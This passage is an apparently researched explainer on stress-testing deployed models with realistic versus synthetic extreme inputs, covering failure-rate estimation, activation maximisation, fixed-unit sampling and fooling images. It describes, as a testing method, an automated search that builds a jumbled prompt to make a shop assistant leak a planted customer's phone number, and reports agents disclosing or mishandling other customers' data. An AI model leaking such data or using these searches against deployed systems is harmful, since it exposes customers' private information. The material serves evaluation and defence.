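# Realistic and synthetic extreme inputs for stress-testing deployed models

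## What a stress test asks of a deployed model

A deployed machine-learning model is one that people or other programs use for real work, such as a chatbot on a shop's website or an image classifier in a hospital. Stress-testing it means running it on a large number of inputs, many of them difficult or unusual, to find out where it fails. The inputs are of two kinds. A *realistic input* resembles what users send, and the tester takes it from past traffic or from a second model trained to imitate that traffic. A *synthetic extreme input* is one that the tester, or more often a program, builds to make a chosen measurement of the model as high as possible, whether or not anyone would ever send it.

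Engineers tested ordinary software with both realistic and synthetic extreme inputs long before chatbots existed, and they had much the same debate about how much a failure counts as evidence. The answer depends on how likely the input that caused the failure was to occur.

### Inputs and their probabilities

A tester treats a model as a function that takes an input and returns an output. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, and a language model takes a text and returns more text. A chatbot's input includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any records the system has looked up, as well as the user's last message. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) faced the same complication with interactive programs in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. They treated a whole sequence of entries, starting from a reset, as one input, which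 works just as well for conversations.

Their programs always gave the same answer to the same input, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same input can therefore produce a harmful reply on one try in a thousand and harmless replies on the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the chance of a harmful reply for each query and found many queries where it was small but above zero, including some that the model refused on most tries.

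A deployed model receives some inputs far more often than others. Customers may ask a shop's assistant "Where is my parcel?" thousands of times a day in slightly different words, and ask about import duty on a harpsichord once a year. The *usage distribution* is the set of inputs a deployed model actually receives, each with its probability, written p(x) for an input x. Software engineers call it the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that it need not match the training data, because developers normally collect balanced numbers of examples so that the model does well in every category, while users' inputs are not balanced in this way.

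An *off-distribution input* is one that the usage distribution makes extremely unlikely or impossible. Examples are a page of random characters sent to the shop's help desk and a picture of pure static given to a classifier of skin lesions. The boundary is blurrier than this definition suggests, because almost any fifty-word message is unique, so its exact wording has a tiny probability even when the message is ordinary. A message should therefore count as off-distribution only if messages *of that kind* are extremely unlikely or impossible. Zhao and colleagues handle this by assigning probabilities to small regions of similar inputs, and by judging how natural a particular input looks within its region.

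A *generative model* has learned a distribution of inputs and can produce new samples from it. For example, one trained on last year's customer messages can write new messages that a customer might have sent. These can serve as realistic test inputs when the real logs are too few or too private to use.

A *target score*, s(x), is the number a tester tries to raise. It can measure almost anything about the model's response. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used response length as one score, since very long responses cost money, and the amount of repetition as another. They counted a response as severe if its score reached a set threshold. For harmful content, the score is often a grade from a second language model.

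The score can also come from inside the model. A neural network consists of layers of small computing elements called *units*. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, its *activation*. In a network trained on handwritten digits, for example, one unit may have a high activation whenever a slanting stroke crosses a certain part of the image. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) uses the activation of a single unit as the score and presents both methods described in the next section.

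### Whether it can fail, and how often it does

Let f(x) stand for the probability that the model fails when it receives x. A tester may want to know whether the model can fail in a given way at all, that is, whether f(x) is above zero for any input. Or the tester may want the *failure rate*, the share of real use that ends in failure:

failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x.

If an assistant handles 200,000 conversations in a month and leaks private data in 40 of them, its failure rate for that month is 1 in 5,000. This rate depends on the usage distribution p(x). A single bad input, however odd, proves that a failure can happen, whatever p(x) is. Estimating the failure rate from a collection of bad inputs also requires knowing how often such inputs arrive.

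The distinction has gone under several names. Frankl and colleagues distinguished "debug testing", which probes a program for defects so that programmers can remove them, from "operational testing", in which the tester runs the program on the mix of inputs it will meet in service and waits for failures to appear. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) separates "failure search" from "risk estimation" for agents that learn by trial and error. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes pre-release tests as a way both to see how a model responds in very unlikely situations and to learn which misbehaviours will occur in use and how often.

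Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, describe a dilemma in testing image classifiers. Test suites that expose many failures tend to be unrepresentative of operational traffic, while representative suites expose few. The dilemma gets worse as the model improves, because a representative sample contains failures only in the same proportion as the traffic.

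Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers tried to elicit the harm, how they scored replies, what kind of attacker they assumed and how they sampled. For example, a judge that flags borderline replies will raise the rate even if the model hasn't changed. Kaur says that applying a test result to deployment requires enough trials to tell signal from noise, inputs that represent deployment, and some reason to believe that good behaviour extends beyond the test prompts. Synthetic extreme inputs do not meet the second requirement, because they are unrepresentative by construction.

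Even a carefully computed probability of failure may not apply to deployment if the test inputs differ from real traffic. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words, and estimated how often twelve language models would respond to such prompts with severe behaviour. Their prompt distribution is explicit and reproducible, which makes it useful for comparing models. But the prompts don't represent real traffic, and the researchers warn against reading the results as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

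### One assistant, two tests

An online shop might have an assistant that can look up orders, addresses and phone numbers. It should tell a customer about her own order but must never reveal anyone else's.

For a realistic test, the shop might sample 5,000 conversations from last month's traffic, have the new version of the assistant write the replies, and check each reply for another customer's data. If two replies contained leaks, the estimated failure rate would be 1 in 2,500, though an estimate based on so few leaks would be quite uncertain.

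Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They gave three agents twelve routine office and service tasks, such as tracking a delivery and processing a refund under company policy. A language model played the user and answered briefly, as real users do. The agents could open files and databases that also held material irrelevant to the task. A second model judged the full record of each run against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed a password-like key. No agent completed every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but mishandled data along the way, by opening records they did not need or writing to the wrong recipient. Nobody was attacking the agents, so ordinary requests can uncover failures. But the testers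 wrote the tasks themselves instead of sampling them from real traffic, so the share of failures does not estimate how often the agents would fail in use.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests business agents with confidentiality questions, which are a step further from ordinary traffic. Some asked for other customers' email addresses, phone numbers or order details, and the right answer was to refuse. The models of that time, given no special instructions, hardly ever did. Instructions to protect confidential data helped, but often made the agents somewhat worse at their ordinary work. A customer could easily type such a question, so these inputs are plausible, but the testers chose them to probe a weakness, and they don't show how many real customers ask.

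To test the shop's assistant with a synthetic extreme input, the tester adds a fictitious customer with an invented phone number to the database. The score is the probability the model assigns to a reply containing that number. A program starts from some message, changes a word, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this thousands of times. The final message may be a jumble of code fragments and broken grammar that no shopper would write. If the assistant replies with the planted number, the shop knows that the record can be reached through the chat and that training the assistant not to reveal it does not reliably protect it. An engineer can act on that immediately, for instance by restricting database lookups to the logged-in customer's record.

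Suppose 40 of 50 such searches succeed. That 80 per cent success rate depends on the search program and the model, not on how customers use the model, so the shop has not learned how often customers' data will leak. But the sample of 5,000 conversations would almost certainly have missed the jumbled message.

### The dispute

Critics of artificial inputs object first that they waste testing effort. Zhao and colleagues complain that testers are likely to spend their budget on failures that are unrealistic or that users hardly ever meet. They cite a 1984 study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs were so rare that they would have taken 5,000 years of day-to-day operation to appear. Frankl and colleagues add that a method that is excellent at finding faults can still leave a program less reliable than a rival method would, if the faults it finds cause few failures in service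 and it misses a few that cause many.

Similar doubts apply to "red teaming", the practice of attacking a model to bring out harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues describe many current test prompts as a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a study of how far such results can be compared, reports that Anthropic has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation.

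Defenders of extreme inputs answer, mainly by pointing to scale, that ordinary inputs cannot reach the failures that matter most. Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed language models handle billions a day. Williams and colleagues, who estimate failure rates by replaying real conversations, concede that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a replay of 1 million. At a billion conversations a day, that failure would happen about 100 times daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also argues that with so many queries, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. Scale also weakens the example of the 5,000-year bugs, because a million copies of a program running around the clock accumulate 5,000 years of execution time in under two days.

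Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, then looked for starting positions from which they still fell. In the median case, finding one fall took about 110,000 attempts with random starting positions and 33 with positions picked using a learned predictor of failure. The predictor chose among positions that the simulation could generate, so the experiment shows that plain sampling is poor at finding rare failures, but it doesn't support testing outside the usage distribution. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists the traditional reasons for doing that: a belief that software ought to be correct in all contexts, the lack of a precise usage profile, and the need to find rare bugs where reliability must be high.

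Frankl and colleagues tried to settle the older form of the dispute mathematically by comparing how reliable a program would be after each kind of testing and repair. They found special cases in which each kind is better, but neither is better in general. Their analysis ranks a bug only by how much it adds to the failure rate, regardless of the consequences, and much of the present disagreement is about that assumption. They note that the results could be applied separately to each level of severity. Without that separation, a reply that misstates a delivery date and a reply that prints out the shop's customer database each count as one failure. Anyone who thinks the second is a million times worse has a reason to look for it even where p(x) is very low.

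Zhao and colleagues leave out attackers because they consider a probability distribution over inputs a poor way to predict what an attacker will do. That restriction is fair for a classifier that sorts parcels in a closed warehouse, where dust and bad light cause most of the problems. But the shop's assistant has a public chat window, so someone who wants the customer data can run the same kind of search as the tester and paste in the result. The assistant's traffic can then include a jumbled message that no honest shopper would type.

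## Activation maximisation and sampling with a fixed unit

In their 2009 technical report, Erhan and colleagues studied what single units inside a neural network respond to. When the inputs are images, a first-layer unit has one weight for each pixel, so researchers can simply display the weights as a picture. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the picture often shows a short pen stroke. This doesn't work for a unit in the second or third layer, because its input comes from other units. The report introduces two ways to picture what these units respond to. Activation maximisation builds a synthetic extreme input, while fixed-unit sampling draws examples from a generative model.

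*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of later work, begins with a precedent for the problem from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired strongly for edges at a certain angle. They had to try one image after another, but a researcher who knows every weight of an artificial network can calculate which change to an image would raise a unit's response.

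Erhan and colleagues aimed to interpret units and compare what different networks had learned. They did not test safety or count failures. Their methods are useful for stress-testing because a tester can replace the unit's activation with another target score.

### Searching for the highest activation

The simplest way to study a unit is to run the whole dataset through the network and look at the images with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues point out that the researcher must then decide how many images to keep and how to work out what they have in common. Often only part of an image causes the high activation, and which part is hard to see. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

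Activation maximisation drops the restriction to existing images and searches all possible ones:

x* = the input x with the largest s(x), among all inputs with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here the target score s(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and the network's weights stay constant. Erhan and colleagues define the activation as the unit's total input, which is the weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below plus a constant called the *bias*. The unit's output is the *sigmoid* of this total, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), which lies between 0 and 1. A larger total always gives a larger output, so the same input maximises both.

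The *norm* ‖x‖ is the length of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Unless the norm is fixed at some number ρ, the problem may have no answer. The activation of a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, so if an image gives a positive sum, doubling every pixel doubles the activation, which can then grow without limit. With the norm fixed, the best input for a first-layer unit is its own weights, scaled to length ρ. Printing these weights is an old practice, and activation maximisation extends it to deeper layers, where no formula gives the best input.

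For those layers, Erhan and colleagues used *gradient ascent*, which raises a score in small steps. They gave each pixel a random value between 0 and 1, then calculated the gradient, which is how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. They moved the image a small distance in that direction and rescaled it so that its norm again matched the average for images in the dataset. They repeated these steps until the activation hardly rose any more. As Nguyen and colleagues note, training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the weights instead of the input.

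The search can stop at a *local maximum*, an image that no small change improves even though a very different image would produce a higher activation. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from several random starts. If the resulting images differ, the researchers suggest averaging them, choosing the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

Fixing an image's norm doesn't stop individual pixels from being darker than black or brighter than white. When Erhan and colleagues forced the pixels of their digit images to stay between 0 and 1, the results got worse, so they dropped that limit. That was reasonable for visualising what activates a unit most strongly, but a tester would have to restore the limit, because a scanner that feeds a digit reader can't produce a pixel with negative brightness.

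Researchers still use the method, with changes that make the images easier to recognise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies it to current types of image classifier and also uses it to make inputs that fool them. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise, as Erhan and colleagues did, but maximises a feature that a second network extracted from the activations of many units.

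### A network that can generate digits

Fixed-unit sampling needs a network that can generate inputs as well as process them. Erhan and colleagues used a *deep belief network*, a type of generative model. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) had shown how to train these networks efficiently. A deep belief network consists of layers of units that are either on (1) or off (0). Each unit turns on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its total input.

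Hinton and colleagues built a deep belief network for handwritten digits. Its lowest layer holds the 784 pixels of a 28×28 image, and the layers above it have 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Ten more units, one for each digit, sit beside the upper layer of 500 and hold the label. The network learned from 60,000 labelled images and misread 1.25 per cent of 10,000 new ones, a very good result at the time for a program with no built-in knowledge of shapes.

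Each connection between the network's top two layers has the same weight in both directions, so the units in these layers influence one another. Below them, the connections that generate an image run only downwards, towards the pixels, and a separate set of upward connections is used for reading an image. To generate a digit, a program must first find a likely combination of states for the top two layers and then work down through the remaining layers to the pixels.

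The program uses *alternating Gibbs sampling* to find that combination, because 2,500 on-off units have 2^2500 combinations, too many to calculate the probability of each. The units within a layer have no connections to each other, so once the program knows the states of one layer, it can draw all the units in the other at once, each with its own probability. It draws the top layer given the layer below, then the layer below given the top, and repeats. After enough rounds, each combination appears with about the probability it has under the model, whatever the starting point.

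The program then makes a single pass down the network, sampling the states of each layer given those of the layer above, until it reaches the pixels. The result is a new image that resembles the training images but is not a copy of one.

Hinton and colleagues also generated digits of a chosen class. They held one label unit on, say the one for "4", and the other nine off throughout the alternation. The top two layers then settled into combinations that go with that label, and the resulting images were fours in a variety of handwriting. These were samples from p(x | label = 4), the distribution of images given the label 4.

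They ran 1,000 rounds of alternation between one image and the next. The University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies*, a short web page about the same network, shows runs that start from random states and last 300 rounds. It says this is not quite long enough for every run to settle on the right kind of image. A tester who stops too early will get images that don't represent what the model has learned.

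### Fixing one unit

Erhan and colleagues replaced the label with a single unit from inside the network. Unlike the label's meaning, the unit's meaning was not known in advance, and they hoped to learn it from the resulting images. They say experiments by Hinton and colleagues inspired their procedure, which runs as follows.

1. Keep only the layers up to the one that contains the chosen unit. That layer and the one below it now form the two-way pair at the top.
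2. Give the units in this pair random states, but set the chosen unit to 1.
3. Draw the two layers in turn, given each other, and hold the chosen unit at 1 throughout.
4. After every 100 rounds, pass down through the remaining layers to the pixels and keep the image.

If h is the state of the chosen unit, the images are samples from p(x | h = 1), the distribution of images the model would produce with that unit on. A researcher can look at many samples or at their average.

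A tester could treat these images as realistic inputs, in the sense that they resemble what the model learned from real data, but the mix of images differs from that in ordinary use. A kind of image that rarely activates the unit will be rare among the samples, even if it makes up most of the traffic.

Sampling with a fixed unit has almost nothing to adjust except the number of samples, whereas activation maximisation needs a suitable step size and a stopping rule. But Gibbs sampling can be very slow to move between different kinds of image. If a unit activates for both fours and nines, a run may produce fours for a long time before it reaches a nine, and a researcher who stopped early would think the unit responded only to fours.

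Fixed-unit sampling also works with fewer networks, because it needs a generative model that contains the unit, whereas activation maximisation needs only a gradient and applies to nearly any neural network. Erhan and colleagues could not sample from their deep belief network after training it further on labels, so they compared the methods before that stage. Most deployed classifiers have had such training. A tester who wants realistic inputs for one of them needs a separate generative model, which later versions for images and text supply.

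### When the two methods agree

For a unit in a deep belief network, the activation determines the probability that the unit turns on when the network receives x, which is p(h = 1 | x). (In the higher layers the network only approximates this probability.) Bayes' rule relates it to the distribution that fixed-unit sampling draws from:

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) · p(h = 1) / p(x).

Here p(x) is the probability the generative model gives x when no unit is fixed, and p(h = 1) is how often the unit is on overall. Because p(h = 1) is the same for every input, activation maximisation in effect searches for the input with the largest *ratio* of p(x | h = 1) to p(x), while fixed-unit sampling mostly returns inputs with a large p(x | h = 1).

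Suppose that with the unit fixed, nearly all samples are the same image, x₊, so their average is also x₊. For any other image, p(x | h = 1) is nearly zero. If p(x) is not also tiny there, the right-hand side of the equation is nearly zero, so the unit hardly ever turns on for that image. The activation is therefore highest at x₊, and the two methods give the same answer. Erhan and colleagues' condition for this agreement is that the samples concentrate around one point strongly enough compared with p(x).

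They add that it is easy to imagine the condition failing, because the units respond nonlinearly. For instance, a unit may activate for several quite different images, so that the samples are varied while the search returns a single pattern. The condition can also fail because of rare images. An image that the model would produce once in a billion times has a tiny p(x | h = 1), but its p(x) is also tiny, so the ratio of the first to the second can be large. Fixed-unit sampling will almost never return this image, however strongly the unit responds to it, but activation maximisation may well find it, because rarity does not lower the image's score.

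Bayes' rule also limits how much fixing a unit can raise an image's probability. The ratio of p(x | h = 1) to p(x) equals p(h = 1 | x)/p(h = 1), which is at most 1/p(h = 1). Fixing a unit that is on in one image out of ten makes no image more than ten times as likely, but fixing a unit that is on in one out of 100,000 can make some images 100,000 times as likely. The method is therefore most useful to a tester when the unit marks something rare.

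Nguyen and colleagues describe activation maximisation and its later variants as versions of one procedure that changes an image in small steps. Each step can have three parts: a move towards images that make the chosen unit respond, a move towards images that are likely under p(x), and a little random noise. With all three, the procedure roughly samples likely images that go with the unit, which fixed-unit sampling also aims to do by a different method. With only the first part, it is plain activation maximisation, which in effect treats every arrangement of pixels as equally likely, even though nearly all of them look like static. Nguyen and colleagues report that plain maximisation on a photograph classifier often produces unrecognisable fine-grained noise, including one image that the classifier labelled "bell pepper". Settings between these two can produce inputs that are both fairly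 likely and high-scoring, and the tilted distribution makes the trade-off between likelihood and score explicit.

### A unit with two weights

A small invented example shows the difference. An input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Only two inputs occur, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and they are equally likely. A unit has weights 3 and 4 and no bias, so its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and it turns on with probability equal to the sigmoid of that activation.

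Both real inputs have norm 1, so the search uses ρ = 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Suppose the search starts from the real input (1, 0), where the activation is 3, and takes steps of one tenth of the gradient. The first step leads to (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next two steps raise the activation to 4.56 and then 4.80. The search converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This input never occurs in the data, and neither does any other input the search produces from its first step onward.

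For fixed-unit sampling, assume that the generative model has learned the two inputs and their probabilities exactly. The unit turns on with probability σ(3), or 95.3 per cent, for (1, 0), and with probability σ(−3), or 4.7 per cent, for (−1, 0). Overall it is on half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of (1, 0) when the unit is on is 0.953 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 95.3 per cent. The remaining samples are (−1, 0).

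| Input | Share of the data | Activation | Chance that the unit turns on | Share of fixed-unit samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 50% | 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| (−1, 0) | 50% | −3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0% | 5 | 99.3% | 0% |

The disagreement comes from the weight of 4. It multiplies x₂, which is 0 in every real input, so it has no effect on the unit's output in practice. If this weight were 0, the search would return (1, 0), the same input that dominates the samples. Real networks can easily have such weights, because in ordinary gradient training the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. When that input is always 0, the weight keeps its random starting value unless another part of training shrinks it. The synthetic extreme input then depends largely on a weight that the data never influenced.

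Multiplying both weights by ten does not make the two methods agree. The unit turns on almost always for (1, 0) and almost never for (−1, 0), so practically all the samples are (1, 0), but the search still returns (0.6, 0.8). The samples concentrate on one point, as the agreement argument requires, but p(x) is zero at the maximiser. The right-hand side of Bayes' rule is therefore zero divided by zero at that point and gives no information about the unit, although the network still computes an activation there.

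Suppose instead that, with the original weights, (0.6, 0.8) occurs once in a million inputs. The search would return it on every run, but fixed-unit sampling would return it only about twice in a million samples, because the unit is on half the time and fixing it can at most double an input's probability.

### Digits and image patches

Erhan and colleagues tried both methods on two sets of small images. The first was an enlarged collection of handwritten digits, with 2.5 million training examples of 28×28 pixels, made partly by distorting existing digits. The second was 100,000 patches of 12×12 pixels cut from photographs of natural scenes. They trained deep belief networks with three layers of units and stacks of denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn to restore a corrupted image. They could apply only activation maximisation to the autoencoders.

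They ran the search for each unit in the second and third layers from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many local maxima. They also fed each unit's image to the network and measured the other units' responses. The image usually activated its own unit far more than the others.

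That result does not hold for every network. Nguyen and colleagues describe a photograph classifier in which an image made to activate the unit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to strongly activate the unit for the similar-looking impala too. They note that in such classifiers, too, searches from different starting points often produce similar images, even for units that respond to several distinct things, such as one that responded to the faces of both people and lions. Nine searches that end at the same image therefore don't show that the unit responds to nothing else. Similarly, a tester whose searches keep finding the same failure has no evidence that it is the only one.

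Activation maximisation produced what looked like fragments of images. In the digit networks these were sharp arrangements of strokes, some of which looked like imitation digits, and in the patch networks they were gratings and corners. Sampling with a fixed unit produced what looked like whole examples that could have come from the dataset. In the patch network, the samples for a given unit all showed much the same pattern. In the digit network, they seemed to fall into one or two groups, and their average looked like a digit or two overlaid digits.

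Erhan and colleagues concluded that the methods serve "complementary purposes". Activation maximisation produces a feature and leaves the viewer to work out which real examples contain it, while fixed-unit sampling produces examples from which the viewer has to infer the shared feature. They thought the digit parts produced by maximisation might represent a unit more accurately than the whole digits produced by sampling, since a whole digit also reflects all the other units involved in generating it. They found the maximised images more interesting but admitted that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods.

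Both methods broke down when the patches grew from 12×12 to 20×20 pixels. The search no longer settled on a single best pattern, and the samples fell into so many groups that their average was uninformative. Erhan and colleagues suspected that both methods had worked on the smaller images only because those images were simple. They objected only to the samples' average, which a tester does not need. If a unit activates for many kinds of input, a tester would want varied samples, provided that the sampling reaches all the kinds.

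### If the unit marks a failure

Suppose a tester defines the unit to be on exactly when the deployed model fails. Then p(h = 1 | x) is f(x), the probability of failure on input x, and p(h = 1) is the failure rate. Activation maximisation looks for the input on which failure is most likely. If the generative model accurately matches the usage distribution, fixed-unit sampling draws inputs that lead to failure in the same proportions as users would encounter them.

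With the online shop's assistant, the search might end at a jumbled message that makes the planted phone number appear almost every time. Fixed-unit sampling might instead produce a message from a woman asking where her mother's parcel is, and the assistant sometimes replies with the mother's address. Only the parcel message is likely to resemble what the shop's customers already send.

The shop cannot estimate a failure rate from fixed-unit samples, because the tester has forced the unit on. Suppose the unit with weights 3 and 4 also has a bias of −10. It then turns on for only about one real input in 2,200, instead of one in two. Fixed-unit sampling still returns (1, 0) in 99.8 per cent of samples, so someone who saw only the samples could not tell that the failure had become a thousand times rarer.

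## How the two methods are applied to large image and language models

Erhan and colleagues tried their methods on images of at most 28×28 pixels. A few years later, researchers were applying activation maximisation to classifiers that sort colour photographs into 1,000 categories. The search easily raised the activation, but often produced a picture that nobody could recognise. Much of the later work, first on images and then on text, has focused on keeping the inputs close to real ones.

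### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. They tested LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. For each label, the program keeps the image with the highest confidence. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random, and stores the result under any label for which it beats the current best. The researchers encoded images in two ways. In one, every pixel varies independently, which produces static. In the other, a formula calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which produces stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to a website had already used such formulas to breed pictures that both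 people and AlexNet could recognise, so the researchers hoped their searches would produce recognisable pictures too.

*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015) describes synthetic images that image classifiers labelled with high confidence, although few were recognisable to people. After fewer than 50 rounds of selection, LeNet labelled unrecognisable images as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Even after 20,000 rounds, its median confidence was about 22 per cent, although the images for 45 categories reached 99 per cent. When formulas were used to generate the images, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence. The researchers called all of these *fooling images*.

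The images contained features of their target categories. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. AlexNet had apparently learned the details that distinguish one category from another, but much less about how the whole object fits together.

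Nguyen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A classifier learns p(label | image), the probability of each label given an image, and so divides the space of all possible images among the labels. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it resembles no photograph. A model that had also learned p(x), the probability of the image itself, could lower its confidence when the image was very unlikely.

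They also tried to repair the networks by adding the fooling images to the training data under a new label. This did not help LeNet. After 15 rounds of retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence on new fooling images from 88 to 12 per cent. But the retrained network had learned to spot the formula's style, so it also assigned the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula. A tester who retrains a model on synthetic extreme inputs and then repeats the same search may see a similar improvement, even if the model handles strange inputs from other sources no better than before.

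### Constraints made by hand

The usual remedy was to search for the image with the largest s(x) − R(x), where s(x) is the target score and R(x) is a penalty that is high for images that don't look like photographs. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list many such penalties. Some discourage extremely bright or dark pixels. Others discourage large differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes the fine-grained noise. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Shifting, rotating or resizing the image at random before each step favours patterns that survive small changes of this kind.

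These constraints improve small areas of the image but do little for its overall layout. A search for "bell pepper" might return pieces of several peppers scattered across the picture, because adding more shiny green skin is an easy way to raise the activation. Researchers tried confining the changes to the centre of the image, or starting from an average of real photographs instead of random pixels. This helped somewhat, but every new rule added settings to choose by hand.

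### Searching inside a generator

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), which replaced the hand-made rules with a second neural network trained to generate images.

The generator, G, turns a *code*, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. G learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their codes, which were the activations in one of the later layers of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. During training, another network learned to distinguish G's images from real photographs, and G learned to make that difficult.

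DGN-AM searches for the best code instead of the best pixels:

y* = the code y with the largest s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

The gradient runs from the chosen unit back through the tested network and the image to the code, while both networks stay fixed. The small penalty on the length of the code (λ = 0.005) discourages extreme codes. The researchers limited each number in the code to a range based on its values for real photographs, which improved the images substantially. The search can only return images that G can generate, so a single step may change a whole object instead of a few unrelated pixels.

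The resulting images looked far more like photographs than earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between an image's activation and how recognisable it was, so a tester can't use activation to judge an image's quality.

The method could also reveal errors that occur on ordinary photographs. In one example from the survey, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning program write "A bird is sitting on a branch" and obtained pictures of branches with no birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and erased the bird with an image editor, and the program's caption still mentioned a bird. The synthetic images had suggested that the program associated branches with birds, and the edited photograph confirmed it.

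DGN-AM generated rather similar images for a given unit. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it repeatedly generated a close-up of one plant on a green background. These images were much like the nine real photographs that activated the unit most, but real photographs of cardoons in general vary far more.

### Realism, target and noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, set out to produce varied images as well as realistic ones. Their update rule has three terms:

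next x = x + ε₁ · ∇log p(x) + ε₂ · ∇log p(c | x) + noise of size ε₃.

The three terms after x are the parts of a search step described earlier: a pull towards likely images (realism), a pull towards the chosen category c (target), and noise. The ε values set their strengths, and ∇ is the gradient.

Nobody can calculate p(x) directly for photographs, but the first term needs only its gradient, which a denoising autoencoder was used to estimate. If R(x) is the autoencoder's cleaned-up version of x, then R(x) − x points roughly towards more likely images.

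As an invented example, suppose that the input x is a single number and that ordinary inputs cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The realism term then pulls x towards 0 with a strength equal to x's distance from 0. If the target term pushes x upwards with a constant strength of 2, the two terms balance at x = 2. With suitable noise, the samples spread around 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.

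| Term removed | Example with one number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | samples spread around 2 | varied, realistic images of the chosen category |
| Realism | x rises without limit | drift towards fooling images |
| Target | samples spread around 0 | generic images of any category |
| Noise | every run ends at 2 | little variety |

DGN-AM fits the same scheme with the code in place of the image. It has a target term and a penalty on long codes, which serves as a crude realism term, but no noise.

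The experimental results were less clear-cut than the table. A version that changed pixels directly produced blurry images and moved very slowly from one kind of image to another. The best version worked on codes and used a better model of which codes are realistic. Its noise setting was 10⁻¹⁷, which is practically zero, yet its images were much more varied than DGN-AM's. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the learned realism term, so noise was evidently not the only source of variety. However, a strong realism term also pulled the images away from the chosen category and towards generic ones.

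Such a rule draws images in proportion to p(x | c), as fixed-unit sampling does, only if the three terms have particular relative strengths and the steps are very small, or if an extra check rejects some of the images. The researchers left out the check and chose the strengths by how the results looked. Their best version weighted the target term 100,000 times as heavily as the realism term. So if 30 of 100 such images show a cardoon in a vase, a tester can't conclude that 30 per cent of real cardoon photographs do.

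### Prompts that stay readable

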